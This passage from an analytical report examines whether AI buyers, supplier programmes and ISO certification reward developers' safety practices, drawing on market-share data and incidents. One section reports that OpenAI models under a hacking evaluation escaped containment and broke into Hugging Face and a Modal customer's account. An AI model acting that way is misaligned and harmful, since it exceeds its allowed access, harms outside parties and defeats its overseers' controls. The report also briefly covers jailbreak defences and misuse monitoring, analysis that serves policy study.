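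Microsoft enforces the rule better than most of the governments described so far. Every supplier in the programme is rated green or red, and Microsoft's purchasing software checks for a green status before a deal goes ahead. A supplier that does not complete its annual self-attestation within 90 days is marked red, and Microsoft will not process new orders covered by the programme until it complies. New suppliers cannot start work until they have completed the self-attestation, according to Microsoft's *SSPA*.

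This brings q, the chance of enforcement in the earlier formula, close to 1. At the illustrative 50% margin, a supplier with $1 million a year in new Microsoft orders at stake could justify spending up to $500,000 a year to keep them. With the one-in-four chance of enforcement used before, it could justify only $125,000.

An earlier version of the condition, in Microsoft's *Program Guide*, required the certificate for "sensitive uses", such as credit scoring, medical diagnosis and tools that could generate election disinformation. It applied only to companies that published AI systems. In March 2026 Microsoft extended the requirement for outside assurance to companies that deploy AI, but it dropped the special rule for sensitive uses, so suppliers with the riskiest products can now choose an assessment instead of the certificate.

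Microsoft also removed a more demanding safety condition. In October 2024, Microsoft (2024) required suppliers to red-team their AI systems and fix any vulnerabilities before deployment. The 2026 edition has no such item, as Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) points out. (Schellman, which certified Anthropic, also assesses suppliers for this programme.) Microsoft (2026) still requires suppliers to document their defences against data poisoning and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, but no item specifically requires anyone to test those defences by attacking them.

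Most of Section K protects Microsoft and the users of the product it is buying. For example, a supplier must report failures that would affect the system's intended uses and must tell Microsoft when it changes what the system can do. The supplier would not obviously have to report that its model had helped someone using a different product plan an attack.

A supplier that submits the ISO certificate must still attest that it meets Section K. But its outside auditor will have checked it against ISO's standard rather than Microsoft's list. Microsoft considers the two a close match, which is probably true of risk assessments and staff responsibilities. The match is weaker for specific items such as jailbreak defences, where Microsoft may be relying largely on the supplier's own attestation.

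### What older ISO certificates changed

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on whether it changes companies' conduct, but researchers have studied older management standards for years. The main difficulty in measuring a standard's effect is that well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would count differences that were already there as effects of the certificate.

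Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American industrial facilities and tried to account for this self-selection. They found that joining ISO 14001 improved facilities' compliance with environmental regulations. This is encouraging because the benefits of cleaner air go mostly to outsiders. But the facilities already faced legal limits on pollution, and the management system helped them stay within those limits. AI developers face far fewer external limits, so a management system may only help them meet targets they chose themselves.

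*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This is roughly what one would expect, since ISO 9001 covers quality, not workers' safety. Certification seems to help most with what the standard covers and customers care about, and only a little with anything else.

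Who pays the auditor also affects how accurate an audit is. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

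AI developers choose and pay their ISO certifiers, and suppliers do the same when they hire assessors for Microsoft, as firms did in Gujarat's pollution audits before the reforms. The Gujarat results may not fully apply to ISO certification, because accreditation bodies supervise ISO certifiers. A large buyer could still copy the reforms by assigning the assessor itself and rechecking a sample of the work.

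### The standard and developer safety practices

The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the main steps a developer can take to protect people outside the contract. "Optional" means the practice falls under one of the 38 listed controls, which a company can exclude if it gives a reason.

| Practice | Status | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Considering harm to outsiders | Covered | An impact assessment, using a method the company chooses |
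| Testing for dangerous abilities | Optional | Testing in general, with no required tests for weapons or hacking |
| Reporting incidents | Optional | A plan for telling users, with no general duty to tell the public |
| Delaying a dangerous release | Optional | Release requirements that the company writes for itself |
| Securing model weights | Absent as a separate control | The company may include theft among its risks |
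| Letting outsiders test the model | Absent | Auditors examine how the company manages its AI |

A developer that takes the standard seriously could fit most of these practices into it. It could list theft of its model weights as a serious risk, bring in outside testers, and forbid a release until they were satisfied. The auditor would then check that the developer had followed its own rules, which is useful because a developer under competitive pressure might skip a step. But another developer could hold the same certificate without doing any of this.

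ISO 27001 covers information security, so it fills part of the gap on model weights. But the scope of a certification, like that of a SOC 2 report, may leave out the computers on which the developer trains its models.

### Whether the certificate becomes a formality

Critics can argue that the certificate will become a routine purchase and stop helping buyers choose between large suppliers once they all have one. Companies that already have compliance departments can obtain it most easily, and they may change very little. In her article for CEPA, Bologa calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" but accepts that it cannot guarantee accurate answers or prevent misuse. She also expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, while large companies absorb it. In that case the certificate would favour large suppliers without making them much safer.

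One argument for requiring certification is that a management system creates what stricter rules will need later: a person responsible for AI risk, and records that a regulator or a demanding customer could ask to see. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave the company "structure around AI-specific risk management". Demand for certificates also gives auditors a reason to train, which could help prevent a shortage like the one that delayed the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessments.

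This reply is fairly convincing for a small software company that has never written down who is responsible for its AI, but less so for a frontier developer, which probably already has a safety team and a published safety framework. The auditors' experience may not carry over either, because being good at checking whether managers approved a risk assessment does not qualify someone to judge whether a model could help make a virus more dangerous.

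The certificate also does not automatically count towards meeting stricter rules. The quality management standard that Europe's standards bodies have published for high-risk AI overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but the two are not interchangeable. Europe also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026 (iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026)), so a buyer could easily mistake the certificate for proof of compliance with the AI Act.

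Buyers could get more from the certificate by specifying what it must cover. A bank could accept it only if the scope includes the training of the model it is buying, and could ask to read the statement of applicability to see which controls the developer left out. It could also use the contract to require, for example, that the developer test whether each new model can help someone develop biological weapons, and that it add this requirement to its management system. The certifier could then check every year that the tests took place. The developer would already be paying for the audit, so the main extra cost would be the tests.

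## How companies choose and switch AI suppliers

A customer can reward a safe developer without setting conditions, by choosing it over a competitor or paying more for its models. This encourages safety practices only if customers know which developers follow them and care enough to choose suppliers on that basis. Surveys give some idea of what buyers value, and spending data is a check on whether their purchases match.

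### What buyers say they want

The survey result most favourable to safety comes from a 2024 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm (quoted in Willison, 2024). Companies' most common reason for moving to a new LLM was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%).

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which promotes itself as a safety-minded developer, so it had an interest in this result. The wording is a bigger problem, because a bank that feared a leak of customer records would have given the same answer as a bank that wanted better tests for weapons risks. Fear of leaks is probably far more common, judging by how little supplier questionnaires cover dangerous abilities. The four figures are also so close that their order may mean little.

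In the same report, Menlo gave a different explanation for an actual shift in business spending. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 34% and Anthropic's had doubled from 12% to 24%, which Menlo attributed to some companies switching from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

A newer survey comes from another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In it, 54% of executives said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, had sped up their use of AI. One reason they gave was that more accurate answers had increased their trust. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, an article about the same survey, includes "brand trust" among the reasons for OpenAI's lead. "Trust" here means correct answers or a familiar name, both of which concern the buyer's own interests.

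A choice experiment would be better evidence than a list of reasons. Researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between two products that differ in price, coding ability, data terms and whether an outsider has tested the model for weapons risks. After many such choices, the researchers could calculate how much extra a manager would pay for the test. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with business buyers of AI.

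Some practices would raise prices very little. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue passed on the full cost of a $5 million annual audit, its prices would rise by 0.025%, or a quarter of a cent on every $10. To recover $500 million in profit lost to a delayed release, as in the earlier example, it would have to raise prices by 2.5%. Customers would also have to wait for the better model, and many would probably mind the wait more than the higher price.

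### Market shares and who measures them

Anthropic ranks first in Menlo's later figures. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, it had 32% of spending on LLMs by larger US companies and successful AI start-ups in mid-2025, ahead of OpenAI (25%), Google (20%), Meta (9%) and DeepSeek (1%). For 2025 as a whole, Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance* gives Menlo's estimates as 40% for Anthropic and 27% for OpenAI.

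OpenAI is well ahead in the a16z survey, with 56% of spending. The Decoder notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI and that the survey covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

Each investor found that a company it had invested in was ahead. This looks suspicious, but differences between the samples could also explain it. Menlo included AI start-ups, whereas a16z left out start-ups that make AI coding tools, which are likely to be some of Anthropic's heaviest users. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, reported different figures again for September 2025: OpenAI 55.3%, Google 13.1% and Anthropic 7.3%.

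Two other sources have no obvious stake in which developer leads. SaaStr reports that Enterprise Technology Research, a survey firm, asked about 500 people which models their companies were using and planned to keep. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts payments. Its data covers more than 85,000 US businesses, and a business counts as a customer if it pays anything for an AI product during the month (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp's latest figures are in Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

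| Figures from | Period | What they measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo | First half of 2025 | Share of spending | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Companies using the developer's models in production | 78% | 44% | – |
| Enterprise Technology Research | March 2026 | Companies using the model and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | 40% |
| Ramp | October 2026 | Businesses paying the developer | 40.6% | 44.8% | – |

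The last three rows can add up to more than 100% because they count each developer's customers, and a company can be a customer of several developers. Ramp put Google at only 4.5% of businesses in January 2026, which is probably an undercount because many companies get Gemini along with other Google software.

Sources differ on which developer leads, but most show Anthropic growing quickly. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 19.5% of businesses had adopted Anthropic in January 2026, up from about 4% a year earlier. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Both developers' figures then rose by about seven points in one month, which looks more like a data revision than a rush of new customers.

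Open-weight models remain a small part of the market. Ramp estimates their use from payments to platforms that offer many models, including Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

### Buying from several developers

Many companies buy from more than one developer. EMARKETER describes this as normal among the large companies that a16z surveyed. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying both OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 8% to 16% in a year. These are presumably percentages of AI customers, since only one business in 25 was paying Anthropic at the start of that year. Companies that use open-weight models mostly add them to what they already have. Among the platform users in June, 85.8% also paid OpenAI, 93.2% paid Anthropic and 96.4% paid at least one, so about 83%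 paid both.

When Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Ramp described switching suppliers as easy, while a16z found it was getting harder. Each may be right about different customers. A firm of 20 people can cancel one subscription and start another in an afternoon. A large company may have connected a model to its internal systems and spent months adjusting its instructions, and it would have to test everything again if it switched. Many of OpenAI's large customers were still using older models because they "work well enough".

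A company with two suppliers can easily move work between them, so its threat to leave over a safety failure is believable. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, describes companies as regularly changing suppliers when a new model comes out, so many buyers could punish an unsafe developer if they wanted to. But a company with two suppliers can also keep both and give the less safe one any work it does more cheaply.

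### Why Anthropic grew

Anthropic had the model that many programmers preferred, and programmers were the biggest customers. This makes it hard to tell how much its reputation for safety contributed to its growth, even though it overtook OpenAI two months after refusing the Pentagon's terms. Some customers with federal connections left over the military designation that followed the refusal.

Menlo dates Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. a16z attributes a large part of Anthropic's gain in spending to coding, and Enterprise Technology Research also credits coding assistants. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Anthropic may also have benefited because companies can buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and often already have a contract with at least one of them.

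Separating these causes would take different evidence. Researchers could compare departments, since an engineer mostly wants code that works, whereas a hospital's compliance office has more reason to care about a developer's caution. If companies chose Claude for its safety, Anthropic's lead should be larger in departments like compliance than in engineering. Ramp began publishing spending by department in November, but its first figures do not break down each department's spending by developer. Researchers could also measure how much Claude use grew at companies tied to one cloud provider when that provider started selling it.

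Another approach is to look at what happens when a competitor improves its product while the developers' reputations stay roughly the same. In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 at a much lower price than Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable widely available model. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter to date and passed $40 billion, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Price and performance evidently influence a lot of customer spending, so less of it can be attributed to a developer's safety reputation.

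The growth of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also counts against the safety explanation. Grok's sexualised images did not deter private companies or federal agencies. In October 2026, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI, about twice the share in June, and it gained more customers that month than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian attributes the growth to a good coding product, a popular agent and a lot of computing power.

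### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 came closer to testing whether customers punish a developer for unsafe conduct. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model when the two models escaped the controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). On the way, they got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform (Claims Journal (2026), in *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had acted on their own.

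OpenAI failed to contain a dangerous test, which harmed outsiders. If business customers cared about developers' safety practices for their own sake, OpenAI should have lost some of them.

The table shows the share of businesses on Ramp that paid each developer. The July and August figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The September figures, and SpaceXAI's for June, are calculated backwards from the following month's change.

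| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXAI | News about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 3.1% | |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 4.0% | Launches GPT-5.6; acknowledges the break-in |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | – | Slows model development |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 4.1% | More incidents emerge; delays a new model |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% | |

OpenAI's share rose slightly. Anthropic's lead widened by 1.3 points over the four months after June, but it had widened by 1.5 points in June alone, before anyone knew of the break-in. Spending also rose. In October, businesses on Ramp spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than the month before and 0.5% more on Anthropic's.

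The break-in may still have lost OpenAI some business. GPT-5.6 and a series of price cuts attracted customers at the same time, so OpenAI might have grown faster without the incident. Companies with annual contracts may not have had a chance to leave yet. Ramp's sample also over-represents technology companies and misses many large corporations. Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it disclosed similar incidents of its own, according to PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Still, a large exodus would have been visible, and there is no public sign that any company cancelled a contract over the break-in or added a clause about how OpenAI contains its tests.

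Banks responded mainly by protecting themselves. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, noted that the breach had not directly affected the financial industry but presented it as a warning to banks deploying agents. By November, American banks were adding stricter controls on agents, more monitoring and kill switches, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (2026).

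In Ramp's data, the share of AI customers using platforms that offer open models grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month from June to August, roughly the same pace as in the first half of the year. The data shows no jump, although some observers thought the incident might push banks towards these models, which they can run on their own computers (PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026)).

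The Australian government had a stronger grievance than most customers. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a public health-statistics portal that held no personal information. The prime minister disclosed the breach on September 24. Australia told its departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026)). The prime minister's department (PM&C) found OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. The department argued that the market rewards developers for building more capable systems quickly, and that regulation should make the incentives for safety just as strong.

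In August, OpenAI slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). In late September, it paused training of its most advanced models and then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Delaying a release is one of the most expensive safety practices a developer can adopt. OpenAI's revenue was growing at the time, so lost sales probably don't explain the delay, although the company may have worried about losing customers later.

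### When customers resisted a safety measure

Anthropic learned that customers may object to a safety practice that affects their data. From June 9, 2026, it kept customers' prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes this as part of the company's safety work. The change affected business customers whose agreements said Anthropic would keep none of their data.

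The purpose was to detect misuse. An attacker can split a cyberattack into many innocent-looking requests across several accounts, and Anthropic can recognise the pattern only by looking at the requests together. This protects the attacker's targets, who are usually outsiders, and also helps customers whose login details have been stolen.

Customers in regulated industries disliked the rule, and Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of it, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. In its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI.

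Price probably mattered too. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol, and Ramp initially blamed the price alone. Kitson reports that Kharazian later mentioned the data retention rules as well. The Financial Times report attributes those rules to the Trump administration, so Anthropic may not have been entirely free to drop them.

On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement it had developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the records stay in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated monitoring looks for misuse and sends warnings to the customer's own staff for review. The system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 without any retention.

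Customers got a developer to redesign a safety measure within three months, which is more than most government conditions on AI suppliers have achieved. They used this power to protect their own data. The new system may be a good compromise, since more customers will accept monitoring if Anthropic's staff don't read their records. But it depends on customers to act on the warnings, which a company will want to do if its login details have been stolen but not if its own managers are behind the misuse. Customers who had no data retention while they waited for the new system also had less monitoring than Anthropic had wanted.

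### Bans on DeepSeek

Companies have been quicker to reject DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because user data could end up in China and Chinese propaganda could influence the answers.

Microsoft had nevertheless begun offering one of DeepSeek's models on its own cloud after testing it. This makes sense if the main worry is data, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights and another company can run the model without sending anything to China. Running the model elsewhere does much less to reduce other dangers. If DeepSeek had not tested whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the weights would be just as dangerous on an American server. Microsoft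 could add filters for its own customers, but anyone else could download the weights and run them without filters.

The bans show that companies will quickly give up a cheap product because of a risk. Companies could see from DeepSeek's location and terms where their data would go, so they did not need an auditor or a long contract. Microsoft later restricted Fable 5 for a similar reason, although Anthropic is American and had changed its data rules to improve safety.

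### When an agent's mistakes cost the customer

The best argument that the market will reward safety is about AI agents. A chatbot that gives a stranger dangerous advice doesn't harm the developer's business customers, but an agent that can edit files, send payments and log in to other systems could seriously damage the company using it. As companies give agents more access, the argument goes, they will want developers that can show their models stay within limits, and outsiders will benefit from the same training.

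Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on agents that can change its customer database, and estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year that they will cause $50 million of damage. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to 10% more for a supplier whose agents don't carry this risk. That is a much larger premium than most of the audits discussed so far would require.

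This reasoning is sound but incomplete. The banks' response to the break-in suggests that buyers take the risk seriously, but they can also limit the damage themselves. A bank that restricts what its agents can reach and installs a kill switch has less to lose if they misbehave, and so has less reason to pay extra for a safer model. Those controls protect outsiders only from the bank's own agents, so they could not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test at OpenAI before any customer was involved.

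The customer's interest also covers only some of the dangers. A customer wants an agent that follows instructions and stays within its limits, but a model that does this perfectly for a bank could also do it for a criminal who wants help with a weapon.

Companies may not yet rely on agents enough for the argument to apply fully. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reasons that if agents were working around the clock without human direction, businesses' AI use would be spread more evenly across the week and weekend use would be rising. Instead, use is steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at the weekend, like other company spending, and weekend use is not rising. This is decent evidence that people still direct most of the work, but an agent can still do a lot of damage within hours of an employee starting it.

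If customers started to demand safer agents, a fairly small group could have a large effect. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies. The median firm in that top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee a month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm overall. A 200-person company at the higher rate would spend about $24 million a year. If it spent all of this with one developer, its business alone would justify about $3 million a year of safety work, given the illustrative 50% margin and one-in-four chance of enforcement used earlier. That would cover a serious outside audit. Most of these heavy spenders are start-ups and other companies in technology, finance and technical services, and there is no public sign that they have asked for such an audit.
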